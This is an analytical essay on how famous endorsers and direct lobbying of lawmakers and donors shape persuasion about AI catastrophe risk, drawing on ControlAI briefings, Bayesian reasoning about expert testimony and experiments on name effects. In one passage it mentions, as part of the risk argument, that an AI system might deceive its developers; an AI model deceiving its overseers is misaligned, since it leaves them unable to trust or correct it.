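# Reputation and Elite Outreach in Persuading Policymakers and Funders About AI Risk

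## What is meant by reputation, access and elite outreach

AI risk here means the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, including the risk that people lose control of it. Some people who worry about it try to persuade the public. Others have approached ministers, legislators, billionaires and their staff directly, and have enlisted famous people to help. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have studied for decades whether famous supporters persuade such powerful people and whether meetings with them change anything, but mostly on other subjects. The record on AI itself is short, and much of it comes from the groups doing the persuading.

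In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes how she briefs British parliamentarians. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at practically everything). The parliamentarian she meets has probably used ChatGPT for help with a speech and not much else. She expects to be asked "How so?" if she opens by claiming that AI could wipe out humanity, and she admits that she lacks the authority to make the case on her own. So she starts with a 2023 statement that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and shows the parliamentarian who signed it. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are (two computer scientists whose research underlies modern AI) and points out the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google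 DeepMind. She then lets the parliamentarian read the list, and sometimes they remark that even Bill Gates is on it.

The list may have had any of three effects. It may have won her a hearing, so that the parliamentarian now thinks the rest of the 45 minutes worth the time. It may have changed a belief, so that the parliamentarian goes home thinking extinction more likely than before. Or it may change a decision, so that a vote goes differently some months later. The scene supports only the claim about the hearing, and only in part, because she brought out the list after the parliamentarian had agreed to meet. The anecdote shows attention during the meeting, but not whether names also help to get one.

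### The terms

Reputation is what an audience believes about the competence and honesty of a person or organisation, based on past conduct. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of several audiences. A scientist can be highly regarded by machine-learning researchers but unknown to the House of Lords, which is why García Martínez has to explain who Hinton is.

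People can also trust someone's competence but doubt their honesty. Some parliamentarians respond to the list by suggesting that the chief executives are hyping AI to attract investment. They don't doubt that Sam Altman knows what OpenAI is building, but they do doubt his motives. García Martínez then cites Hinton, who quit Google to speak about the risks, and employees who gave up equity to do the same.

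A brand is a looser concept than a reputation. It is the set of associations that a name calls up, whether or not they concern competence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Confuse Reputation With Brand* ties brand to what a company has promised its customers, and reputation to the company's credibility. *Conceptualizing, Measuring, Managing Customer-Based Brand Equity* (Keller, 1993) defines a brand's value by how much better people respond to a product under its own name than to the same product with an invented name or none. This definition carries over well to politics, where the product becomes a message and the customer becomes a minister. The equivalent of brand value is then the source effect, the difference in response when the same message comes from a different speaker or endorser. An experimenter can measure it directly by keeping the message fixed and changing the name.

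Reputation transfers when standing earned in one field makes people more likely to believe a claim in another, or when one person's standing makes people more likely to believe someone else. The signatory list involves both. Gates earned his standing in software and philanthropy, but the claim is about machines that nobody has built yet. García Martínez gains credibility from the other signatories. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models the transfer of reputation between firms whose only asset is their name and whose customers cannot see when it is sold. In the model, a market for names always exists, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. A parliamentarian is better off than those customers because she can see that the adviser is not Hinton, but she can't easily tell how much of the rest of the briefing Hinton would endorse.

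Elite outreach is direct contact with officials, legislators, large donors or their staff, as opposed to campaigns that address the public. When it succeeds, it produces access, meaning a meeting or conversation with a decision-maker or a senior aide. Someone controls who gets access, and getting that person's approval leaves some record, so researchers can count access far more easily than measure influence.

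A count of meetings still depends on which politicians are included. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) used British government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 to count meetings with ministers about AI. It found at least 530 for the AI industry and its allies, and about one for ControlAI, which had focused on backbenchers and peers. (lgonza declares a conflict of interest as a member of a community that collaborates with ControlAI.) Both sides had access in the ordinary sense, but a backbencher can only propose amendments to a bill that a minister's department has written.

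### Five stages of influence

The scene with the list presented three claims as if they were one. There are five stages once we add what a politician says in public and what the decision achieves, and success at one stage does not prove success at the next.

| Stage | What has happened | Something an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A decision-maker or senior aide has talked with the advocate | A meeting held, as a diary or disclosure register shows |
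| Belief | The listener finds the claim more probable, or more serious, than before | An answer in a survey |
| Public statement | The listener has taken a position under their own name | A signature |
| Decision | The listener has used the power or money they control | A vote or a grant |
| Result | The decision has altered something outside the building | An effect on AI development, such as a safety test that a company would otherwise have skipped |

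Belief is the hardest of these to see. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor the meeting was a waste of time, so she goes by what they do afterwards. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), calls a public stance a verifiable signal that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it.

A lawmaker's signature on ControlAI's British statement is good evidence of what they publicly support, but weaker evidence of what they believe. The statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a priority, which is true whatever the signatory thinks of the risk. It then asserts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A lawmaker could sign all of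 that in good conscience without a settled view on extinction.

The stages also don't have to come in order. A legislator can vote for a safety bill because the party whip said to, without having met anyone about it or formed an opinion. A donor can be fully convinced about AI risk and still give the money to malaria nets.

Scholars of social movements divide the process in a similar way. Andrews and Edwards (2004), reviewing research on advocacy organisations, distinguish between setting the agenda, gaining access to the places where officials decide, winning favourable policies, monitoring how officials carry them out, and making lasting changes to institutions' priorities and resources. They separate these stages because different causes operate at each, so an organisation may matter a great deal at one and hardly at all at another. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) objected that earlier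 research had looked almost exclusively at the passage of laws. Their study found strong signs that the American environmental movement had spurred Congress to put environmental issues on its agenda, an effect that counting laws would miss.

*Social Movements and the Policy Process* argues that gaining access to the policy process is the most effective way for a movement to affect policy, because authorities are often more willing to include a movement than to grant its demands. If so, being included is only weak evidence that the policy a movement wants will follow.

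### Why AI-risk groups went to the few

Five organisations recur in this history.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is the research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that did much to shape the argument that superintelligence could kill everyone.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, publishes open letters, makes grants and lobbies governments.
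- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), in San Francisco, does research and advocacy and published the 2023 statement.
- ControlAI is, according to Andrea, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, a non-profit that works to avert extinction risks from superintelligence, and it does so largely by briefing lawmakers.
- Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a grantmaker that draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and it has long been one of the largest funders of work on AI risk.

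The AI risk community is small. When the Canadian Parliament held hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, the witnesses Andrea lists included people from ControlAI, MIRI and FLI.

One reason AI safety groups approach powerful people is that the movement is small. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy, estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. ControlAI had about three people working on the whole British parliament, which is enough to brief a fair share of its members but too few to canvass the country.

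AI risk is also hard to explain in a slogan. To show why an AI system might deceive its developers, an adviser first has to explain that engineers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and then address the listener's own experience of the product. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. The explanation takes most of an hour, and the listener needs a chance to ask questions.

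Another argument for elite outreach is that few people make the decisions. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and in any one country a few ministers and officials would write the rules for them. On this view, persuading one of these decision-makers is worth more than persuading ten thousand voters.

Transformer adds a motive that outsiders tend to miss. Many in the field feared that publicizing the idea of superintelligence would start a race to build it. They had some grounds for this, because Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), which set out the dangers, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

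ControlAI is more hopeful, because it thinks the main obstacle is lack of awareness and expects each supporter to make the next one easier to win, including in other countries. It began in Britain with no supporters, but in Canada, Germany and the United States it could open by saying that dozens of British lawmakers had already signed. Their names lent the campaign some credibility with legislators there, as Hinton's and Gates's names had done to a greater extent in Britain.

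### The case for the public first

Critics of the inside route say that politicians respond to what they think their constituents want, and that the AI industry is strongest on the inside. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own. Andrews and Edwards suggest more generally that when groups face opponents with more money and more influence over officials, their best opportunity may be mass mobilisation or disruption.

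Working in private also reduces trust. Transformer quotes Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, as saying that outsiders find it hard to know whether to believe a group's stated motives when those motives lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking. Support that depends on a few people can also be lost when they leave. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group, spent 15 years building a caucus of Conservative MPs. By lgonza's figures, the caucus had more than 130 members at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

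Advocates of public campaigning would probably like to copy the Big Ask, a campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in Britain in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. But most people in Britain already accepted that climate change was real, whereas AI-risk groups would be asking the public to accept both the problem and the remedy at the same time.

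Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks that the public, once roused, would not ask for what these groups want. He told Transformer that a popular movement would end up campaigning on data centres and child safety and drop extinction, and that a clumsy one could damage the field's two best assets, its expert credibility and the vague public support for regulation. Some polling supports his view. In a survey by the Seismic Foundation, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites another finding from Seismic, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries: concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while messages about existential risk multiplied. The fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that the messages were working, though it does not show that they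 caused it.

In practice the two routes overlap. García Martínez takes polling into her meetings because lawmakers engage more readily with a subject their voters care about. Andrews and Edwards discuss a study which found that American state legislative staff distrusted polls and relied on interest groups and the media to tell them what constituents thought. An insider's briefing can therefore be how public opinion reaches a legislator. MIRI treated the public as a distraction for decades but now appeals to it. Its president, Nate Soares, has toured with a book and spoke at the March protest. A group with three staff is probably right to begin with meetings, but it is less clear whether meetings alone can take it from gathering signatures to influencing decisions, where its opponents have more money and already have access.

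### Selection and the counterfactual

Any answer to that must deal with two difficulties, and an invented example shows both. Suppose a group writes to 100 legislators and encloses a letter for them to sign. Twenty agree to a meeting, and 10 of them then sign. Of the 80 who never meet the group, 4 sign. The group announces that 50% of the legislators it briefs sign, compared with 5% of the rest, and credits its briefings with the difference of 45 percentage points.

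But the 20 agreed to meet because they had read about AI, sat on the science committee, or already disliked technology companies. Suppose 8 of them would have signed after reading the letter, without a meeting. Then the briefings produced 2 signatures, raising the rate among the 20 from 40% to 50%. The other 35 points come from selection, the distortion that arises when the people who agree to meet, or whom a group picks out, were already more favourable.

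The figure of 8 is the counterfactual, meaning what the officials would have done without the contact. In real life nobody observes it. The counterfactual matters again when a bill on the subject comes to a vote. Suppose the bill passes by 60 votes to 40, and both of the extra signatories vote for it but would otherwise have voted against it. Without the group, the bill would still have passed, by 58 to 42. The briefings changed two officials' minds and votes, but the same law would have passed without them.

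The cleanest remedy is for the group to pick 10 legislators at random from the 20 who have agreed to meet, brief them this month, and brief the other 10 after the letter has closed to signatures. On these numbers, it should expect about 5 signatures from the first 10 and 4 from the other 10, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Small campaigns therefore learn little from their own figures, even when they are careful.

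Selection effects can be partly corrected. In calculating how often a ControlAI meeting leads to a signature, lgonza excludes politicians who already supported the campaign, but not those who were already leaning towards it. García Martínez first sought out parliamentarians interested in AI and later relied more on cold outreach, which should reduce selection by the group but does not affect who replies. Selection can also make a group look less effective than it is, as when it spends its time on sceptics.

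Outside events also make it harder to know what would have happened without the meetings. García Martínez says the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development helped her campaign, and either could have swayed a lawmaker who never met her. Andrews and Edwards argue that most political outcomes result from many organisations at once, together with public opinion, opponents, allies and the institutions themselves. They cite Paul Burstein's work on American equal-employment law, which found that white attitudes were becoming more supportive of racial equality before the civil rights movement began, and that the movement added urgency.

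## Theory of when a famous name should persuade

The names on the 2023 statement don't all deserve the same weight, and Hinton's should presumably count for more than Gates's. We can use probability theory to work out how much each name should persuade a listener who knows little about AI, and then use the result as a standard for judging how officials respond in practice.

### The value of a single warning

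Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence ought to change a belief. In its odds form it reads:

*odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability that this person would give the warning if the risk is serious, divided by the probability that they would give it if the risk is not serious.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 5% chance that AI risk is serious, or odds of 1 to 19. A machine learning specialist then warns her about it. She thinks such a specialist would warn her with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it isn't, so the warning multiplies her odds by 8. They become 8 to 19, or about 30%. Now suppose a film star warns her instead. Film stars support a lot of causes, and she thinks this one would warn her with probability 0.5 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it isn't. This warning multiplies her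 original odds by 1.25, which raises her estimate from 5% to about 6%.

Fame matters only if it changes one of the two probabilities in the formula. A famous scientist may be more careful than an obscure one because more people would notice a mistake, and that would lower the chance of a false alarm. Or she may get so many requests for her signature that she no longer reads closely what she signs, which would raise that chance.

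The minister had to supply the 0.8 and the 0.1 herself. A forensic laboratory can measure such rates by giving its examiners samples of known origin and counting their errors. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) considers jurors and judges weighing an expert's opinion. If they reason about the opinion instead of deferring to it, its weight depends on this kind of test record. No such record exists for warnings of AI catastrophe. A colleague who thinks specialists are alarmists might put the chance of a false alarm at 0.4, which makes the ratio 2 and leaves him at about 10%. Bayes' rule can't settle whether his estimate of specialists or the minister's is right.

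### Long lists of signatures

If a second specialist has reached the same conclusion independently, the minister multiplies the odds by 8 again, which gives 64 to 19, or about 77%. If the second specialist is only repeating the first, she should stay at 30%.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) shows why a second person repeating a claim doesn't always add evidence for it. When two people, X and Y, both believe a claim, the combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for X multiplied by a second ratio, which is the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees with him either way, so the second ratio is 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

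Most real cases lie in between. If the second specialist would endorse a correct warning from the first with probability 0.9 and a mistaken one with probability 0.6, the second ratio is 1.5 and the minister's confidence in the warning rises from 30% to about 39%. Goldman describes two ways for the second specialist to add something. The second may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or may have heard the first's reasons and looked hard for flaws in them, and would have said so after finding one.

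This limits the value of long lists. If a hundred film stars had formed their views independently, and each signature had a likelihood ratio of 1.25, together they would multiply the odds by nearly five billion. No sensible minister would move that far, because she would guess that many of them had read the same article or signed because a friend did. After the first few names, the most useful signature comes from somebody who reached the conclusion by another route or used to disagree.

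She will find it hard to tell who that is. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that scientists constantly have to depend on each other. They rely on co-authors whose work they couldn't repeat, and they drop lines of research because colleagues have dropped them. Some of this dependence is healthy and some is herding, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field well can tell the difference.

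A list also leaves out the people who declined to sign it. Suppose the field has 1,000 specialists who behave as the minister supposes. If the risk is serious, about 800 of them will warn. If it isn't, about 100 still will. An organiser who asks all 1,000 and gets 100 signatures has an impressive document, and has also collected strong evidence that the risk is not serious. Silence counts against the claim on a smaller scale too. If one specialist warns and another looks into the question and declines to, the minister should be at about 9%, not 30%. (A specialist who was merely too busy to answer tells her very little.)

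*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) gives an unusually full account of such refusals. In it, MIRI's president describes how he and Yudkowsky gathered endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They emailed famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey and got few replies. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment. Most elected officials also declined, though some praised the book in private. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also did well with people they could reach through a slight personal connection, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry.

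The national security result is the most informative of these because Soares says how many people he asked and how many agreed. But seven is a small number, and he doesn't explain how he chose them. The reluctance of people in AI is harder to interpret. They know the most about the technology, so their refusals could be strong evidence, but an employee may keep quiet to avoid trouble at work. Someone can also recommend a book as important without agreeing with the claim in its title.

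Soares also suggests asking people who dismiss the risk what they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers don't. This is a reasonable question for a minister who has never thought about the subject, but it works much less well on one who has met an equally distinguished scientist on the other side. Levy observes that long-running disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides.

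### Costly and interested warnings

Specialists can raise false alarms because they are mistaken or because they want something, such as attention. A specialist's sacrifice helps the listener judge whether the alarm is self-serving, but not whether it is mistaken.

Suppose that 80 of 100 specialists would sincerely warn of a risk if it were serious, and 10 would warn if it were not. Of those 10, four would honestly believe the warning and six would enjoy the publicity. Now suppose that warning means leaving a well-paid job, which half of the sincere specialists would do and none of the others would. Then 40 would resign and warn if the risk were serious, compared with 2 if it were not. The ratio of true warnings to false ones rises from 8 to 20, and one such warning raises the minister's estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 5% to about 51%. But if all 10 false alarms had been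 honest mistakes, 5 of those specialists would resign, and the ratio would still be 8.

| Who warns | Chance of the warning if the risk is serious | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Minister's belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, at no cost | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 30% |
| Specialist who resigns, where most false alarms are insincere | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 51% |
| Specialist who resigns, where all false alarms are honest mistakes | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 30% |
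| Specialist who profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |

When García Martínez answers a suspicious parliamentarian by citing Hinton, who left Google, and the employees who gave up equity, she has a good reply to the charge of hype, but not to someone who thinks these people are sincerely mistaken. The size of the sacrifice also matters, because a researcher who was about to retire, or who has a better offer elsewhere, gives up less than it seems.

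A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it has a financial interest in it, because they are likely to give it whether or not it is true. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The two groups may have studied different drugs, so the gap needn't all be bias. Even so, a reader who knows these figures should learn little from another company study that finds no fault with a drug.

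AI executives' warnings are hard to interpret because their interests could point either way. A chief executive who calls his own product dangerous may be inviting regulation that would cost him money, which makes the warning resemble a sacrifice. He may also be advertising how powerful the product is, or asking for rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Soares quotes the American politician J.D. Vance arguing that AI regulation would entrench the existing companies. A listener who agrees with Vance will assume a company would ask for regulation whether or not the danger was real, and will give its request a likelihood ratio near 1.

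Critics can direct the same suspicion at people who study AI risk. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to attract funding, and many AI risk researchers live on grants from donors who already worry about the risk. Levy notes that scientists in general depend on grants and care about prestige, and he doubts that an outsider can judge whose incentives distort their views more. His doubt is probably too pessimistic about extreme cases, such as a scientist on a tobacco company's payroll, but it seems right about AI, where almost everyone who knows the subject well has a stake in it.

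### Experts outside their field

Gates is an expert in another field, so neither the specialist nor the film star is a good model for him. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls such experts epistemic trespassers when they pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested these claims and found no such benefits. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud, and manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his vitamin C campaign.

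Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions require evidence or skills from several fields, and he calls these hybridized questions. His example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe looks like another hybridized question. A computer scientist may know how an AI system could come to pursue goals its developers never intended, but whether it could then defeat the people trying to stop it depends on computer security, military affairs and politics. Even a computer scientist of Hinton's standing is trespassing on other fields to some extent if he puts a probability on human extinction, and a retired general may know something relevant about military affairs that he doesn't.

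Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing: that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that the expert's own evidence already settles the matter, and that the expert's skills carry over. He expects to hear the last one most often, and answers it with research on skill transfer. In one experiment, Cincinnati schoolboys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But Brazilian children who could do the sums needed to sell corn and peanuts in the street failed at similar sums on paper in school. Skills transfer best between similar settings. Even when they transfer, the newcomer lacks the new field's evidence and has no record of good judgement there that anyone could check.

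Other philosophers are more lenient. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But outsiders almost always lack a sense of whom to defer to and when to be cautious in dissent, which comes only from long experience in a field. Some of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* took the middle view that their training might let them speak about neighbouring fields better than a layperson, though not as well as a specialist. Ballantyne himself reports a study that fits this view. Professional historians and high school students had to explain a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents. The specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places still did better than the students.

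Honesty probably carries over to a new field more easily than competence. A person who has told inconvenient truths about banking for thirty years is unlikely to start lying about AI. In the earlier example, such a record would rule out the six specialists out of 100 who warn for the publicity, but not those who are honestly mistaken, and people are mistaken more often outside their own field. A respected outsider therefore deserves a ratio above 1, but well below a good specialist's.

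Ballantyne recommends that experts who trespass on another field work with a specialist in it, because their conclusions are better supported if the specialist has tested them and found them sound. This suggests that someone like Gates could usefully bring a specialist to a meeting and vouch for her. The minister may not be able to judge the specialist but may already trust Gates. Levy thinks people choose experts this way anyway, by extending the trust they already have to new people and new claims. A famous name should therefore be least persuasive to listeners who distrust the institutions that made the person famous.

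### Two theories of lobbying

All of this assumes an undecided minister who wants to know the truth. Political scientists disagree about how often lobbyists target such people.

*Informational Lobbying* (Matt_Lerner, 2020) reviews the main theories of lobbying. In one group of theories, lobbyists trade money or favours for votes, while in another they persuade a legislator by giving her information she lacks. The information may be about the policy or about her career, such as a poll showing that her constituents want a bill. She knows that the lobbyist wants something, so she discounts claims he would make whether or not they were true.

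Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which the persuasion theory has difficulty explaining. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain it by treating lobbying as help for allies rather than an attempt to change minds. A legislator cares about more issues than she has time and staff to pursue. The lobbyist offers her a "legislative subsidy" of policy research, political intelligence and labour, which she can use only for goals they share. This lets her do more about the issue than she could have done alone. To an outsider she seems to be working for the lobbyist, although she is pursuing her own goals.

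Lerner describes a rival theory by Austen-Smith and Wright, in which groups lobby their friends to stop opponents from winning them over. If they are right, persuasion still matters, but its effect is to keep existing support from collapsing, which is very hard to observe.

The two main theories of lobbying make different predictions about a famous visitor. If lobbying works by informing, the visitor should meet undecided legislators who know little about AI, and surveys before and after the meeting should show that their beliefs changed. A specialist should change their beliefs more than a celebrity would. If lobbying works by subsidy, the visitor should meet allies, whose beliefs will hardly change because they are already convinced. Those allies should then ask more parliamentary questions, table more amendments, and perhaps hold a hearing. A Nobel laureate who gives evidence at that hearing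 subsidizes the ally's work by attracting journalists and providing something to show colleagues. For most other purposes, an unknown lawyer who can draft an amendment would be more useful than a laureate or a celebrity.

The theories are compatible. A group like ControlAI may well inform a legislator at the first meeting and help with her work from then on. But the theories call for different measurements, because a researcher who only counts a legislator's activity after meetings could mistake the effects of that help for persuasion.

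### Scarce attention, and what the evidence should show

A visitor has to get a meeting before he can inform or subsidise anyone. In 2009 the average member of the US House of Representatives had 16 staff and the average senator had 43, to cover every issue. Far more people want meetings than an office can see, and a scheduler who knows nothing about AI has to choose among them in a few minutes. A well-known name makes that choice easier, because the scheduler can be fairly sure that the meeting won't be embarrassing, and the legislator may simply want to meet the person. Neither reason depends on whether the warning is true, so a film star whose likelihood ratio is 1.25 may get a meeting as easily as a specialist whose ratio is 8. Lerner describes the same mechanism for campaign contributions, which may not change votes but give contributors more chances to make their case if legislators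 see them first. A field experiment with donors and congressional offices has tested this directly.

An official gives up little by agreeing to a half-hour meeting. She needs evidence to change her mind, and more than that to vote against her party or a large industry. Suppose the minister would fund a small study if she thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was serious, but would fight her colleagues for a law only at 60%. If one specialist raises her estimate to 30%, she will fund the study but won't fight for the law. On a contested law, the industry will also send its own specialist, who has looked into the matter and disagrees, and her estimate will fall back to about 9%. Voters and party managers will be watching too. Lerner is 65% confident that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't paying attention to.

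So a famous name should have a large effect on access, a smaller one on belief, and the smallest on contested decisions. Attrition is another reason to expect this pattern. Suppose a famous name raises the number of legislators who agree to a meeting from 20 in 100 to 40. If one in four of the 20 extra meetings changes a belief, and one in five of those changed beliefs changes a vote, the name has produced 20 extra meetings, 5 changed beliefs and 1 changed vote.

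The evidence could contradict this theory in several ways. If celebrities shift beliefs about a technical risk as much as specialists do, listeners are responding to fame rather than competence. If a list of 300 names persuades people far more than a list of 10 similar ones, they are giving weight to extra signatures they should mostly ignore. If allies do more work after a visit but their opinions stay the same, the visit helped them act rather than persuaded them, as Hall and Deardorff argue. And if a few meetings with well-known scientists regularly turned opponents into supporters on bills that industry was fighting, the predicted order would be wrong.

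## Experiments on whether the source changes the judgement

Scientific journals are a good place to test these predictions. An editor sends a manuscript to specialists who can check it for themselves, so a famous name on it should matter less to them than to a minister who can't. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran such a test with a finance paper that two economists at Chapman University had written together. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, and other researchers had cited his work about 54,000 times. Sabiou Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42 citations. (Both men are also among the authors of the study.)

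The editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The paper was not online, so nobody could look up who had written it. For the main comparison, Huber and colleagues used 313 reviewers whose invitations had named no author, so that the name couldn't affect who agreed to take part.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
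|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Compared with no name, Smith's name roughly tripled the odds that a reviewer would let the paper through, and Inoua's roughly halved them. Smith's ratio of about 3 falls between those of the specialist (8) and the film star (1.25) in the previous section. The comparison is loose because these odds describe a group of reviewers rather than one person's belief.

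Some of this deference may be sensible, because a laureate's papers are probably better than a novice's on average and no reviewer can check everything. But the reviewers also answered six questions about the manuscript, and Smith's name raised the ratings on all six, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which a reviewer can judge by looking at them. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others.

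Other researchers learned the author's name from the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the email named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody. The name raised agreement by about 8 percentage points but cut rejections by about 26 points. The theory predicted the opposite order, with the largest effect on access. The likely reason for the difference is that a review takes hours of work, while a kind recommendation takes no extra work. A famous name probably has its largest effect on whatever is easiest to give, which for a minister is a meeting.

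The experiment used one paper by one laureate, and other kinds of status may matter less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports that an author's country or university made little clear difference to reviewers. Smith was also an economist writing about finance, so the experiment measures the effect of a reputation in roughly the field where he earned it, not how well it transfers to another field.

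### The Gates name and donors

Gates is the harder case among the signatories of the 2023 statement because he earned his reputation in another field. In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List (2020) tested whether naming his foundation affected charitable giving. In December 2009 TechnoServe, a charity that helps farmers and small businesses in poor countries, wrote to 61,466 Americans who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter promised that a large donor would add two dollars for each dollar the recipient gave. Half the letters named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as that donor, and the other half left the donor anonymous.

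Within three months, 1.06% of the people who saw the foundation's name had given, compared with 0.84% of the others. The average letter brought in 44 cents with the name and 31 cents without it. The relative gains are large, but the name added only about two donors per thousand letters. Both groups received the same matching offer, so the name must explain the difference. People who had seen the name were still more likely to give after the matching offer had ended.

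The extra donors were mostly people who had previously given to anti-poverty charities that the Gates Foundation supported. Among people whose addresses came from other kinds of charity, Karlan and List found no effect of the name. In a separate survey of 1,000 Americans, donors to such anti-poverty charities were 15 percentage points more likely than other respondents to know which causes the foundation supports. This looks like an effect of reputation rather than fame, because the name seems to have persuaded only people who knew the foundation's record on poverty. The two groups of donors may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about poverty. But if the same pattern holds for AI, Gates's signature should persuade mainly those who already think he is a good judge of AI.

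Karlan and List also tested whether the name changed people's opinion of the charity. In a 2020 national survey, they told some respondents that the Gates Foundation was one of TechnoServe's largest donors. This raised the share who rated the charity very good or excellent by about 7 percentage points, from 27%. The average rating changed by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale. The effect also disappeared when respondents read that the donor had researched the charity before giving. Perhaps respondents had taken the name as a sign of careful research, and no longer needed it once they knew about the research. Karlan and List concede that this weakens the result.

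The rating website Charity Navigator ran a test on about a million visitors. Some saw a link to a list of charities that fight child malnutrition, and others saw a link that described the same list as the Gates Foundation's picks. The link with the foundation's name raised 1.6 cents per visitor, compared with 0.7 cents for the other link, but it did not increase the number of people who gave. Only about 80 visitors gave anything, so a few large gifts could account for the whole difference.

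### Celebrities, sharing and belief

*Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a Twitter experiment, run in 2015 and 2016, that measured what a celebrity's name adds to a message someone else wrote. The researchers recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities, including musicians, actors and television personalities, and nine organisations. Each let the researchers post pro-vaccination messages from their account. A computer drew the messages at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved.

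The celebrity's account either posted the message directly or retweeted it from an ordinary user, usually a student. Twitter showed readers only the original author and the person who had passed the message to them. So when a fan retweeted the message, her followers saw the celebrity's name only if the celebrity's account had posted the original. Those followers liked or retweeted the message 72% more often when the name was visible. Messages from the nine organisations, which worked on health or public advocacy, had a similar advantage over messages from ordinary users, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on glamour. In a smaller sample, where the researchers controlled which followers retweeted, the effect was about as large but could have been due to chance.

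Speaking in one's own voice helped even more. A celebrity's direct followers knew she was involved either way, but they liked or shared a message about three times as often when she posted it herself as when she retweeted someone else's. Signing an open letter is more like retweeting, so an organisation that can persuade a famous scientist to write her own article may get more attention from it than from her signature.

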